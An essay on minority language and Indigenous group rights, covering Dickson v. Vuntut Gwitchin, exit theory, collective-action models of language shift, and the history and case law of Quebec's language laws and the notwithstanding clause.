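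In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), four of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the rule. They held that the Charter binds the Vuntut Gwitchin government and that the rule did, on first examination, breach Dickson's right. But section 25 says that Charter rights must not detract from the rights of Aboriginal peoples, and the majority held that it protects rules that express "Indigenous difference", meaning interests connected with a people's distinct culture, prior occupation of the land, prior sovereignty or part in making treaties. They held that when such a rule conflicts irreconcilably with an individual's Charter right, the collective right prevails. Dickson had suggested reserving one of the four council seats for a Whitehorse resident, but the majority thought this would weaken the link between the people's government and its land.

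The judges disagreed about a question much like Kymlicka's. Two dissenting judges said that section 25 strongly protects Indigenous rights against challenges from outsiders but generally does not apply when members challenge their own government. They thought the Vuntut Gwitchin therefore had to justify the rule in the ordinary way, and had failed because they had not looked for a less restrictive one. The majority refused to create a separate test for "internal" claims. Among other reasons, they said that the text of section 25 makes no such distinction and that people sometimes disagree about who is a member. Martinez's children show how serious disagreements over membership can be.

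The judges used similar words, but they were classifying claims by who brings them, whereas Kymlicka classifies measures by whom they restrict and why. The residency rule is hard to place in his scheme. It limits a member's political liberty for the sake of the people's connection to its land, so it looks like an internal restriction. But the majority also noted that living in the remote village helps leaders resist outside influence, as an external protection would. It added that courts need "great caution" when an Indigenous person sues their own community. This gives a people more leeway in disputes with its own members, where Kymlicka would give it less, though he shares the majority's worry about outside judges.

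Justice Rowe went further than either side and would have held that the Charter did not apply, because the Vuntut Gwitchin had never agreed to it and had their own constitution, with equality rights and a procedure for challenging laws. This is close to the result Kukathas would want, although Rowe reached it by asking which governments the Charter was written for.

The majority said that section 25 cannot shelter discrimination between men and women, because other parts of the constitution guarantee Aboriginal and Charter rights equally to both. That limit would have helped Martinez and Lovelace, but how much protection it gives is still unclear. Watson Hamilton, Hamilton and Koshan (2025) report in *Charter Sections 15 and 25* that the Federal Court has since applied *Dickson* to uphold three more residency rules for candidates, which required a year on the reserve at Swan River, six months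 at Sucker Creek, and a home on or within ten kilometres of the reserve at Sawridge. The Sawridge claimant pointed to the history of women losing their status, but the judge found too little evidence linking that history to the rule.

Koshan, Hamilton and Watson Hamilton (2025), in *The Dissent in Dickson v Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation*, criticise the dissenters for treating individual rights as the way to protect Indigenous women, and for overlooking the women who govern Indigenous communities and exercise their collective rights. They also note that Dickson won a seat on the council in 2025, presumably after meeting the residency requirement.

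Dickson's case was much milder than the others. She kept her citizenship, and the rule required only people who wanted to govern to move. But it shows a gap in the idea of exit, which assumes that people are either in a group or out of it. Many members of small Indigenous nations live in cities for work or hospital care and still belong to the nation. Because they haven't left, their freedom to leave doesn't answer their objection to such a rule.

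### Leaving a province

Making exit real would therefore take much outside interference. Someone must ensure that children learn enough to live elsewhere, that leavers have something to live on for a while, and that women don't lose their children by going. Kukathas can accept help that the state offers to everyone, such as welfare payments or adult classes. He cannot accept compulsory schooling for children whose parents object, because that would let the state decide what groups teach. But his theory relies on exit to excuse everything else that groups do, so it seems reasonable to ask them to allow at least the education that makes leaving possible.

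Leaving a province like Quebec is in some ways much easier than leaving a Hutterite colony. The Charter gives every citizen the right to live in any province, and a family that moves to Ontario can take its savings and furniture and come back whenever it likes. If ease of departure were all that mattered, Quebec could impose far more on its residents than a Hutterite colony could on its members.

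Kukathas's argument doesn't justify Quebec's limits on access to English public schools, because it depends on more than the ease of leaving. He lets groups make their own rules because their members accept those rules by associating. A province makes laws for everyone in its territory, including people who have always opposed them, and its residents have their own claim to be there. A woman can leave her church without moving house, but she would have to move to leave Quebec's jurisdiction. Kukathas also opposes the use of state power to preserve cultures. His theory would let French speakers found French-only clubs and private schools, but it wouldn't give their government a reason to close English public schools to anyone.

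David Hume had made a related objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He asked whether a poor peasant who "knows no foreign language or manners", and lives from day to day on small wages, can really choose to leave his country. This objection is a particular problem for language laws. A Quebecer who speaks only French will find living in Toronto much harder than her bilingual neighbour would, so a law that left children with little English would make leaving harder, even though its justification depends on their freedom to leave. The English lessons in Quebec's French schools weaken the objection only to the extent that they make leaving practical.

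An independent nation has even less justification for relying on exit. Kukathas himself says that a person can leave a group only if the wider society is open to her, and when the group is a whole country, that depends on whether other countries let its citizens in. A Dane can move within the European Union, but most people in the world have no such right.

Private groups can produce the same problem without any law. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association that shuns a family and then ostracises any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only using their freedom to choose their company, yet the result resembles apartheid and some citizens can't escape it. The freedom to leave therefore depends on having somewhere to go outside the group's influence, and larger groups leave fewer such places.

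The parents in *Gosselin* might have secured an English public school by moving to Ontario, but they would have had to leave the home they wanted to keep. The fact that they could move doesn't justify their own government in making them choose.

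## Whether members who abandon a language are getting what they want

The parents in *Gosselin* wanted English schooling for their own children, but that doesn't mean they wanted a Quebec without French. A couple in Montreal could want an English school for their son and a French-speaking city for him to live in afterwards. If enough such families choose English schools, they may together produce a result none of them wanted. A law restricting that choice would then help them get what they want, and it would be hard to object to it, as Habermas and Appiah do, in defence of their choices. But if the families are content with the result, a defender of the law needs an argument like Taylor's appeal to survivance.

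### A hundred families

Suppose a small language community consists of 100 families, each deciding whether to bring up its children in the majority language. A family that switches gains 3 units of benefit from better jobs and a wider choice of schools and books. Each switch also takes 0.05 units from every family, including the one that switches, because there is one fewer household to talk to and the local school and newspaper come a little closer to closing.

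Suppose 100 families share a language. A family that switches to another language gains 3, but each switch takes 0.05 from every family. Switching therefore leaves a family 2.95 better off than staying, however many others have already switched, so every family switches. Each then gains 3 but loses 5 from the 100 switches, and ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had switched. Economists call this a collective action problem. No family has miscalculated, yet all would have been better off under a rule that stopped everyone from switching.

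Now suppose each switch makes every family worse off by only 0.02. Everyone still switches, and each family loses 2 from all the switches but still ends up 1 better off overall, so a rule against switching would take that gain away. Restriction serves the members' own interests only in the first case. The dividing line is a loss of 0.03 per family per switch, and nobody can tell which side a community is on by watching whether families switch, because all 100 do so either way.

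Even the first community might keep its language without a law. If 61 families signed a contract to keep it and the other 39 switched, each signatory would lose 1.95, instead of the 2 it would lose if everyone switched. The loss would shrink further if more families signed. Kukathas could accept this contract, since it binds only people who agreed to it. But the 39 families that didn't sign would each gain 1.05, so every family would rather stay out.

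Families also differ in how much they gain from switching. Suppose 20 of the 100 gain 8, perhaps because a parent already works in the majority language, while the other 80 gain 3, and each switch makes everyone 0.05 worse off. If all are free to switch, they all do, and the 20 each end up 3 better off while the 80 each end up 2 worse off. A ban would prevent the 80 families' loss but also deny the 20 their gain. A fee of 5 for switching would work better, because only the 20 would pay it. If the community shared the proceeds equally, the 20 would still end up 3 better off and the 80 would break even. In practice, a fee like this would mostly stop poor families, however much they stood to gain, but the example shows that a collective action problem doesn't automatically justify banning everyone from switching.

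The gain from switching may also shrink as others switch. If it comes from getting a job ahead of neighbours who speak only the old language, much of it disappears once they switch too. Suppose the gain falls from 3 to 1 by the time everyone has switched. If each family loses 0.02 per switch, each ends up 1 worse off, so the community was in a trap even though it seemed to be choosing well.

### How a decline feeds itself

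A language also becomes less useful as people leave it. Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz of Cornell University built a simple model of this process in *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), a one-page paper in *Nature*. They imagine two languages, X and Y, in a population where everyone can meet everyone else and each person speaks only one of the two. The share speaking X is x. The status of X, written s, is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the social and economic opportunities X offers compared with Y. The share of X-speakers then changes over time as follows:

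dx/dt = c[(1 − x) · x^a · s − x · (1 − x)^a · (1 − s)]

The first term is the rate at which Y-speakers take up X, which rises with X's number of speakers and its status. The second is the rate at which X-speakers leave for Y. The constant c sets the speed of switching, and the exponent a sets how strongly the number of speakers affects it. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of declining languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. To their surprise, a was roughly the same everywhere, at 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

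The share of X-speakers stops changing when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by x(1 − x) leaves x^(a−1) · s = (1 − x)^(a−1) · (1 − s), which rearranges to

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a − 1))

When a is greater than 1, this balance is unstable. If more people speak X than the formula requires, X spreads until everyone speaks it, and if fewer do, it dies out. With a at 1.31, a language with a status of 0.40 survives only if more than about 79% of the population speaks it. At a status of 0.55, the threshold is about 34%. According to *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, the fitted status values for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua lie between 0.26 and 0.46, and even at 0.46 a language needs about 63% of the population to speak it.

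These thresholds are much less certain than they look. If *a* is one standard deviation higher, at 1.56, the threshold for a status of 0.40 falls to 67%, and if it is one standard deviation lower, at 1.06, the threshold rises to 99.9%. If *a* is below 1, the balance becomes stable and both languages last. Abrams and Strogatz also chose whatever status value made the curve fit, rather than measuring status directly, and *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* calls giving such parameters a clear meaning a tough, unsolved problem. An official in Cardiff can't use the model to work out how much a new Welsh television channel would raise the status of Welsh.

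The model also leaves out people who speak both languages. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) added them and applied the result to Galicia in north-west Spain, where most people spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish. Its parameter k, between 0 and 1, measures how easily a speaker of one language becomes bilingual instead of switching completely. For each level of status there is a minimum k. Below it the lower-status language dies out, as before, but above it that language survives alongside a lasting group of bilinguals. Galician had a fitted status of only 0.26, but its k was 0.80, which the paper attributes to its similarity to Castilian.

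That explanation is open to doubt, because k comes from the same data it is supposed to explain. *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (2023) criticises Mira and Paredes for never properly quantifying similarity. Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010), in *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, define k as the probability that a bilingual, rather than a monolingual speaker of the other language, replaces a monolingual speaker who disappears. On that definition, k could depend on parents and schools as well as on vocabulary. If parents can give their children the majority language and keep their own, they can get most of the gain of 3 without imposing the loss on their neighbours.

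Bilinguals don't always use both of their languages. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* (Uriarte and Sperlich, 2021) studies the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales, where schools produce a steady flow of new bilinguals. In its model, bilinguals choose a language for each conversation, and any group of them settles into a convention in which some always use the majority language. The predictions fit street use of Basque and daily use of Irish and Welsh well. Two strangers in Bilbao may both prefer Basque and still talk in Spanish, because each can be sure only that the other knows Spanish. Neither gets what they want, but helping them doesn't require a law. In Wales, staff who speak Welsh can wear an orange badge to let customers know, which restricts nobody.

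Later work has kept the 2003 model's main prediction. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes extinction as almost unavoidable once a language has too few speakers or too little prestige, unless its status rises or the pressure to conform weakens. But a model that counts how many people switch doesn't measure whether they are glad they did, so it would show a decline to zero for both versions of the 100 families.

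### Waiting to see what others do

In *Identity in Formation* (1998), the political scientist David Laitin studied Russian-speakers in Estonia, Latvia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan after the Soviet Union's collapse made them minorities in countries with other national languages. He took into account what families expected other families to do, using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a tipping point, at which enough people have changed their behaviour that everyone else soon follows.

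For example, suppose 100 families share a language. Keeping it is worth 0.1 to a family for each other family that keeps it, while switching is worth 4 whatever the others do. A family then does better by keeping the language only if it expects more than 40 others to keep it. If every family expects the others to keep it, they all do, and each gets 9.9. If every family expects the others to switch, they all switch, and each gets 4. A rumour that others are switching could be enough to cause this.

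In the first game, a family gains by switching even if everyone else stays, so the temptation returns as soon as the government lifts the rule. In a tipping game, a temporary measure may be enough, because families who can rely on one another to stay have no reason to leave. A government that wants a permanent restriction therefore can't justify it by tipping points alone.

Laitin predicted that Russian-speakers in the Baltic states would move to the national language slowly for about a generation and then in a cascade. He thought they would have preferred a job market with room for Russian, but each family that took one of the few places in an Estonian school gave the others a reason to hurry. In *Exchange on David Laitin's Identity in Formation* (Laitin, Kolstø and Mylonas, 2025), he concedes that this didn't happen in Estonia. He cites a survey in which about 19% of Russian-speakers had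 moved towards a full Estonian identity, with no sign that the rest were following. The others ranged from people nostalgic for the Soviet Union to loyal citizens who had good jobs but didn't speak Estonian. Laitin now describes the change as slow and linear, partly because membership of the European Union let young people look for work abroad instead.

The Norwegian scholar Pål Kolstø, reviewing Laitin's predictions in the same exchange, adds that governments make many of the decisions that Laitin attributes to families in his model. In 2018, for instance, Latvia decided to make all state-financed secondary schools teach only in Latvian. Laitin had good reasons to expect a cascade, and his error suggests that a government shouldn't restrict schooling based on a predicted tipping point unless it can show that families are reacting to one another.

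### A law that makes refusal polite

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks a weaker language in regular contact with a stronger one will usually lose speakers unless the law intervenes. In his lead essay in *The Linguistic Territoriality Principle* (De Grauwe, Van Parijs and colleagues 2011), he argues that people in a mixed group tend to pick the language whose weakest speaker knows it best, because this excludes as few people as possible. If three Flemings talk with one French speaker, they will probably speak French, since even the Fleming with the weakest French speaks it better than the French speaker speaks Dutch. People also learn a language faster when they expect to use it, so French gains learners too. Van Parijs sums up this process as "the kinder the people, the unkinder the languages" and names it after the political scientist Jean Laponce.

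Van Parijs proposes a territorial rule. Each language gets a territory where the law requires it in public schools, government offices and courts, and sometimes on commercial signs and in large firms. The law doesn't restrict private conversation. He prefers rules that apply to places over rules that apply to people with a certain mother tongue, partly because people can move but can't change the language they grew up with. He considers Quebec's school law close to a rule about people, because it depends on where the parents went to school.

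He doubts that people could save their language voluntarily. When they choose a school, parents who want the language to last are in the same position as the families in the first game, and so are shopkeepers who want to keep their customers. Without a law, people would have to constantly monitor and punish each other to keep everyone using the language. They would also have to be unpleasant, for example by pretending not to understand a customer. With a law, a clerk can say "Sorry, I'm not allowed to serve you in French," and nobody need take it personally.

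The second reason is original, and it identifies a real advantage of law over social pressure. But the first assumes that the parents would rather all keep the language than all give it up, which is what we need to find out. Van Parijs's main argument, which doesn't rely on this assumption, is that speakers of every language are owed equal dignity, and that a language has equal standing only if it comes first somewhere. He even denies that linguistic diversity is good in itself. The dignity argument gives the Flemish a good answer to a French speaker who moves to Ghent and expects everyone to adapt to him. It is weaker against a Flemish couple who want a French school, since their choice doesn't seem to humiliate anyone.

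Helder De Schutter presses this point in the same collection. He imagines speakers of a smaller language who have their own schools and hospitals but still gradually shift to a larger neighbouring language through marriage and other contact. He thinks this wrongs nobody. People have a right to speak their language and have the state recognise it, but no right to have others speak it, just as opera lovers have no right to an audience of other opera lovers. A law that stopped speakers from shifting would use them for the sake of those who want the language to last.

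Van Parijs calls the comparison with opera misleading. A school has to teach in some language, and he sees a rule about which one as not very different from a rule that children must learn mathematics. He may be right that no fundamental liberty is at stake, but that doesn't give the couple a reason to want the rule. De Schutter's objection applies fully to the community in which each switch causes a loss of 0.02, and to the 20 families with most to gain. It doesn't apply to the other 80, because the rule both restrains and benefits them.

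### Telling a trap from a choice

Since families leave in all of these cases, we need to know how they would answer questions about situations that haven't happened.

| | Considered choice | Collective action problem | Tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the example assumes | Each switch costs every family 0.02 | Each switch costs every family 0.05 | Staying is worth more the more others stay |
| Would a family switch if all the others kept the language? | Yes | Yes | No |
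| Would it accept a rule that bound every family, including itself? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long would it want the rule? | Not at all | As long as switching pays | Until it trusts the others to stay |

Surveys often ask an easier question, such as whether the language matters or ought to survive. Families in all three columns can honestly say yes, because even those who gain by switching lose something when their neighbours switch. The answer may also be what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't bind him. A father who tells an interviewer that the language must be saved doesn't have to enrol his daughter in a school that teaches it. He may want to sound loyal, or he may mean that other people should save it.

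A gap between how much people say they value a language and how much they use it proves little by itself about whether they are getting what they want. The parents Van Parijs describes would produce such a gap, because they value the language and still leave it. So would people who care little about the language but are too polite to say so.

Surveys give better evidence of what people want when they ask about the respondents' own children. In a 2011 survey that Laitin cites, 32% of Russian-speakers in Estonia preferred schooling in Estonian for their children, another 25% preferred schools that immersed children in Estonian, and about 37% preferred Russian schools. Later school data showed 28.9% of Russian-speaking pupils in the first three grades learning in Estonian. If families had been reluctantly switching to keep up with others, we would expect more children in Estonian schools than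 parents who wanted them there, and the figures don't show that. In the upper grades, nearly all Russian-speaking pupils were taking most subjects in Estonian, but the state required it. The comparison is rough because the survey and the school data cover different people. It also can't show what parents would have preferred if they had known that everyone else would stay in Russian schools.

Laitin also used an experiment that makes polite answers less likely. Listeners rated two voices reading the same text in different languages, without knowing that both voices belonged to one person. In the Baltic states, Russian-speakers gave high marks to fellow Russian-speakers who could speak the national language. In Kazakhstan, they looked down on Russians who spoke Kazakh. The experiment measures a language's status more directly than fitting a curve does. It also shows whether people who switch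 face contempt from their own group, which could keep some families in a language they would rather leave.

Votes come closest to the question in the table's third row. A family can, without hypocrisy, vote for a rule that binds everyone while planning to switch if it fails. The families who lose 0.05 per switch should vote yes, and those who lose 0.02 should vote no. But many voters have no children at school. They would suffer from other families' switches and give up nothing under a ban, so they have reason to vote yes in either community. If 60 of 100 voters are in that position, the rule passes even if every parent opposes it. It would be fairer to count separately the votes of people the rule would stop. Even then, a majority shows only that most of them expect to gain, as when 80 families outvote 20.

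Votes, too, can overstate support for a language. In a large electorate one vote almost never decides the result, so a voter can support the language with little risk that his vote will bring in a rule he dislikes. General elections are weaker evidence still, because people also choose parties for their tax or health policies. If a rule had an expiry date and parents voted on it again after living under it, the second vote would be more convincing evidence.

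Van Parijs doesn't want each town to vote on its language regularly because, he argues, newcomers could decline to learn the local language and wait until they had the numbers to change the rule. He would have voters fix the borders once, in a democratic settlement covering a larger area, and he concedes that some will call this less democratic. He also refers to a scheme in the Romansh-speaking part of Switzerland that lets a language community keep its protective rule after it becomes a local minority. Fixed borders make sense as a defence against settlers, but they remove the best evidence that the members themselves still want the rule, because they give the same protection to a community that is trapped and to one that has changed its mind.

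Parents' reasons can help where votes are missing. Lazdiņa and Marten (2021), in *Why do Russian-speaking families in Latvia choose Latvian-medium education?*, interviewed Russian speakers who had sent their children to Latvian-language pre-schools and schools, to find out what inside and outside the family had led to the choice. Their three cases can't show how common any reason is, but other researchers could ask many more families the same questions. A mother who says her son's friends had all left the old school is describing a tipping point. One who says she would have stayed if the school had taught physics is describing a poor service. Others want to be able to talk to more people, and *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that language loss can come from a shared goal like this. Better jobs are the hardest reason to interpret, because parents in all three columns could give it.

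Poor services are the easiest cause to test for, because a government can improve them and see what families do. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on software for Hakka, a Chinese minority language, similarly counts switching as a problem only to the extent that unequal support causes it and speakers would otherwise have kept to their own language. If a good school in the old language fills up, the earlier departures were partly a response to bad schools, and the government has not had to restrict anyone. If it stays half empty, parents may still face a collective action problem, since the better school may not outweigh the gain from switching. The government could then ask those parents whether they would accept a rule that included their own children. If most of them said no, it could no longer claim to be acting on their wishes.

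## Quebec's language laws: whom they restrict and on what authority

Quebec's governments have not separately asked the parents restricted by the school rule whether they accept it. They have relied on ordinary elections and on their constitutional powers, and judges have spent about forty years deciding how far those powers go. Some of the laws restrict employers or shopkeepers and others restrict French-speaking families, so a good argument for one law may not support another.

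### From free choice to Bill 96

Bill 63, the 1969 law that confirmed parents' choice of the language of schooling, also required school boards to offer courses in French. Under Bill 22, the 1974 law, the education ministry tested whether children knew enough English to attend an English school, so French-speaking parents could still enrol a child who had learned English from neighbours.

According to the Supreme Court of Canada in *Gosselin*, the ministry had difficulty administering the tests of children's English. In 1977 the Charter of the French Language, often called Bill 101, replaced them with a rule based on parents' schooling. With exceptions for families already in the system, a child could attend an English school only if a parent had gone to an English elementary school in Quebec. Officials can check a parent's schooling more easily than a six-year-old's English, but under this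 rule a child could no longer qualify by learning English.

The 1977 rule also shut out English-speaking Canadians who moved to Montreal from Toronto. Canada responded in 1982 with section 23 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Mondaq's *Commentary On The Decision In Procureur Général Du Québec* says the section was meant to remedy Quebec's restrictions and the difficulties of francophones in other provinces. It lets Canadian citizens who attended primary school in English in Canada send their children to English schools in Quebec, and it gives French-speaking citizens a matching right elsewhere. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's categories as too narrow, and in 1993 the legislature rewrote them to count English schooling anywhere in Canada. Quebec has never brought into force the part of section 23 based on a parent's mother tongue, so a British couple who settle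 in Montreal must normally use the French public schools.

Bill 96, adopted in 2022, extended the 1977 charter's workplace rules to firms with 25 to 49 employees. The rules had previously applied only to firms with 50 or more. The bill also required more French on shopfronts and capped enrolment at English-language CEGEPs at 17.5% of all college students. CEGEPs are public junior colleges that students enter after high school, usually at 17, for two or three years of preparation for university or a trade.

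### Whom each rule binds

| Rule | Who must comply | Who escapes it | Effect on French-speaking Quebecers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French as the normal language of work | Firms with 25 or more employees | Most smaller firms | Protects employees, restricts some owners |
| French on commercial signs (since 1993, other languages may appear if French predominates) | Businesses, whatever language their owners speak | Signs with political or religious messages | Restricts shopkeepers a little |
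| French public schools | Francophone and immigrant families | Most Canadian anglophones, and anyone who pays for an unsubsidised private school | Removes an option |
| Cap on English CEGEPs | The colleges | Students eligible for English schooling, who have priority | Makes an option scarcer |
| Plan to close English CEGEPs to ineligible students | Francophones, and allophones, whose mother tongue is neither French nor English | Students eligible for English schooling | Removes an option at 17 or later |

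The workplace rule comes closest to a pure external protection. In the 1970s, English-speaking owners ran much of Montreal's business, and a French-speaking clerk often needed English to get promoted. The law gave her the right to work in French and made her employer pay for the change. The rule also restricts a francophone who would rather run his export firm in English. But he has chosen to employ other people, and they have an interest in the language he uses with them.

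The school rule is the least like an external protection, because most of the people it binds belong to the majority it is meant to protect. If the aim was to stop newcomers from joining the English side, Quebec could have applied the rule to immigrants' children alone. Applying it to everyone restricts more members, but it also makes the law harder to call hostile to newcomers, because immigrants can see that their francophone neighbours are under the same rule. Francophone parents therefore lose an option partly to make the rule fairer to immigrants, and a government ought to tell them so.

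### Signs: French required, English not excluded

Valerie Ford's wool shop had a sign with the word "wool" in French and English. She and other retailers challenged the rule that allowed only French on signs, and in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988) the Supreme Court agreed with them. The judges accepted that the aim of protecting French was "serious and legitimate" (quoted by Alexi, a legal research company) and that it was rationally connected to making the streets look French.

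The Supreme Court of Canada held that freedom of expression includes the choice of language, even in advertising. According to *Ford Case* (Beaudoin, 2015), the decisive point was that the province had offered no evidence that it needed to exclude other languages. The court added that a rule making French clearly predominant could be justified. Under such a rule, Ford could keep the English word on her sign in smaller letters, and a newcomer would still see which language the province used.

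The judges ruled on 15 December 1988. On 22 December the legislature passed Bill 178, which kept outdoor signs in French only and used the notwithstanding clause to protect the ban from Charter challenges based on free expression and equality. The dispute then went to the United Nations, in a case usually known as *Ballantyne v. Canada*. One of the complainants, Gordon McIntyre, was an undertaker in Huntingdon, where about 5,600 of the 15,600 inhabitants spoke English. A language inspector had told him that his sign, "Kelly Funeral Home", broke the law. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993), his was the only one of the area's seven funeral homes run by an English speaker for the English-speaking community. The ban also applied to languages other than English. In another case from the same period, prosecutors charged a man who had put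 up a welcome sign in 35 languages outside his bakery.

The Committee found that the ban violated freedom of expression. Like the judges in *Ford*, it thought that protecting French did not require a ban on English, since the law could have required both languages. It added that a state may choose its official language but may not stop people from using another one outside public life.

The Committee rejected the complainants' other arguments. It held that they could not claim minority rights, because English speakers are a majority in Canada as a whole. It also found no discrimination, because the ban on advertising in English applied equally to McIntyre and to a French-speaking merchant who wanted English-speaking customers.

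The Canadian courts had decided the last point differently, holding that the ban discriminated on the basis of language. The Committee was right that the rule also bound francophones, which is easy to forget when people call it a restriction on outsiders. But it burdened anglophones much more, because McIntyre could not use his own language or his customers' language on his signs, while a francophone competitor lost only a way of reaching a few more people.

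Bill 178's override expired in 1993, the year of the Committee's decision, and Quebec did not renew it. According to the Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages' *The Supreme Court of Canada declares void Quebec's provisions on French-only signage*, the province then passed Bill 86, which adopted the principle of French predominance. The override's five-year limit seems to have given the legislature an occasion to accept the compromise the judges had offered in 1988, although international criticism and a calmer political mood may have mattered more.

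### Schools: what *Gosselin* did not decide

Nearly all the parents in *Gosselin* were born in Quebec and had gone to French schools there. They relied mainly on Quebec's own Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which forbids discrimination based on language. They argued that if the province runs English public schools, it must open them to every child.

The Supreme Court of Canada replied that Quebec's rule carries out section 23, which gives a special right to each province's linguistic minority. If members of the majority could claim the same right on equality grounds, it reasoned, the compromise behind section 23 would be destroyed. No part of the constitution outranks another, so judges cannot use equality rights to cancel a right that the constitution expressly grants. The judges pointed to laws about Indigenous peoples and denominational schools, which would also be invalid if general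 equality rights applied to them without regard to the constitution's other provisions.

The judges didn't rank the survival of French above a parent's choice. They didn't ask whether French needed these particular children, and they would presumably have reached the same result if the language had been in no danger. By the same reasoning, English-speaking parents in Alberta could not use equality rights to claim places in the province's French minority schools.

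This is close to an argument Kymlicka could make. A right that belongs to a minority because of its situation loses its point if everyone has it, as an Indigenous fishing right would if any angler could claim it. But the comparison is weak because fish are limited and English schools in Quebec would probably welcome more pupils. The better reason for keeping others out would be that a large intake of francophones could change the schools for the children they were meant to serve. That may be true in some towns, where it could justify limits on numbers more easily than it could justify a province-wide rule.

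Section 23 also specifies whom a province must admit but leaves open whether it may admit others, and the judges in a later case confirmed that Quebec can authorise more English schooling than the constitution requires. The constitution therefore permits the exclusion of francophones without requiring it, so the legislature still owes the parents a reason for its choice. Quebec also did not take part in the compromise in the usual sense. Inroads' *Safety Valve for Canadian Unity* notes that Canada adopted its 1982 constitution without a referendum or the consent of Quebec's legislature.

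The later case concerned families who had found a way around the rule. Section 23 also gives citizens the right to English schooling for all their children if one of them has received it in Canada. Some parents therefore paid for a child to spend a short period at an unsubsidised English private school, known as a bridging school, and then applied to the public English system. In 2002 the legislature told officials to disregard time spent at these schools, and the families sued.

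In *Nguyen v. Quebec (Education, Recreation and Sports)* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada again accepted the aim of protecting French but found the means excessive, because completely disregarding part of a child's schooling went further than the problem required. The judges didn't want to restore free choice either, and said that a short stay at a private school doesn't show a genuine commitment to English education. Officials would have to assess each child's whole record, including the time spent in each programme, when the family made its choice, what else was available and whether the child had learning difficulties.

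The judges also decided the case of a father named Bindra. Quebec had given his daughter special permission to study in English, then told officials to ignore that schooling when he applied for his son to study in English as well. The judges held that Quebec need not grant such permissions, but that once it had, it could not deny the rights that followed, because section 23 aims to keep a family's children in one school system.

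The judges gave the province a year to replace the rules, and in 2010 it adopted a points system under which a child generally needs about three years of private English schooling to qualify for publicly funded English schooling. Using past schooling as evidence of commitment is fair to parents who are committed to an English education for their children, but only those who can afford private school can provide that evidence.

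Quebec had to show that it had restricted the constitutional rights of Ford and the *Nguyen* families no more than necessary. The *Gosselin* parents had no constitutional right that applied, so nobody had to weigh their loss against the benefit to French.

### The override in use

Quebec could not simply override the judgment in *Nguyen*, because the notwithstanding clause does not apply to section 23. Francophone parents lack this protection because section 23 doesn't cover them, and the legislature can override the general right to equality that they might use instead.

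Quebec used the notwithstanding clause in 1988 to override the ruling against it in *Ford*. In Bill 96 it applied the clause to the whole Charter of the French Language before any court had found a violation. It could do this because the judges in *Ford* had also held that a legislature need not justify an override, as long as it declares one in the proper form. CityNews' *Quebec's Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Quebec's Court of Appeal followed this rule in 2024 but worried that it could let governments sidestep protections and make abuses by the majority more likely.

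Canada had defended the clause before the UN Committee by arguing that judges shouldn't have the final say on every question of rights, because citizens also settle questions of justice through the people they elect. Many Quebecers also see the override as protection from a constitution the province never accepted, and as a partial replacement for the "distinct society" clause that failed with the Meech Lake Accord. This is a good reason to doubt that federally appointed judges should settle Quebec's language policy, but a weaker reply to francophone parents, whose complaint is against Quebec's own legislature and could have been made under Quebec's own human rights charter.

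The usual safeguard is that an override lapses after five years, so voters can judge it. Louis-Philippe Lampron, a law professor at Université Laval, objects that this does little to protect minorities, who by definition lack the votes. Francophone parents who want English schools for their children are also a small minority of the electorate, even though they belong to the linguistic majority. As with the 100 families, voters without children at school can keep such a rule in place without being restricted by it themselves.

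On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on another law that Quebec had protected in the same way, Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Six of the seven judges held that the legislature had validly used the override, according to the court staff's summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). According to the law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), Justice Martin, the seventh, also thought Quebec had met the formal requirements, but did not decide whether there are any other requirements. Of the other six judges, three said there are none, and three said that a legislature may not use the override to impair or extinguish a right permanently.

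Bill 96's override lasts five years at a time, but a government that intends to renew it for as long as French needs protection comes close to saying that the override will last indefinitely.

The judges also split on what a court may do while an override is in force. Four held that a court may declare that a law violates rights, even though the law continues to apply. Three of the four would have made such a declaration about Bill 21. The fourth, Martin, thought it unnecessary because she would have struck down the main provisions under a separate guarantee of equality between men and women, so the court issued no declaration. A Saskatchewan case that is largely about such declarations is due for a hearing in March 2027 (Hartery 2026, *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*).

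A declaration wouldn't restore anyone's access to a school or college. It could still matter when an override comes up for renewal, because legislators and voters would know that judges had found a violation. Joe Ortona, chair of the English Montreal School Board, which led the challenge, said after the ruling that the campaign would continue in provincial elections, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026).

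### Colleges and adults

Quebec's school rule has always stopped at the end of high school, and governments have recently tried to push it further. In June 2026 the Coalition Avenir Québec, then in power, tabled Bill 8, which would apply the rule to vocational training and adult education. The premier's office argued in Cabinet de la première ministre's *Promesse tenue* (2026) that 78% of allophone workers whose highest education was in French mostly use French at work, against 19% of those who finished in English. (The comparison can't show how much of the difference the schooling caused, since people who already preferred English were more likely to study in it.)

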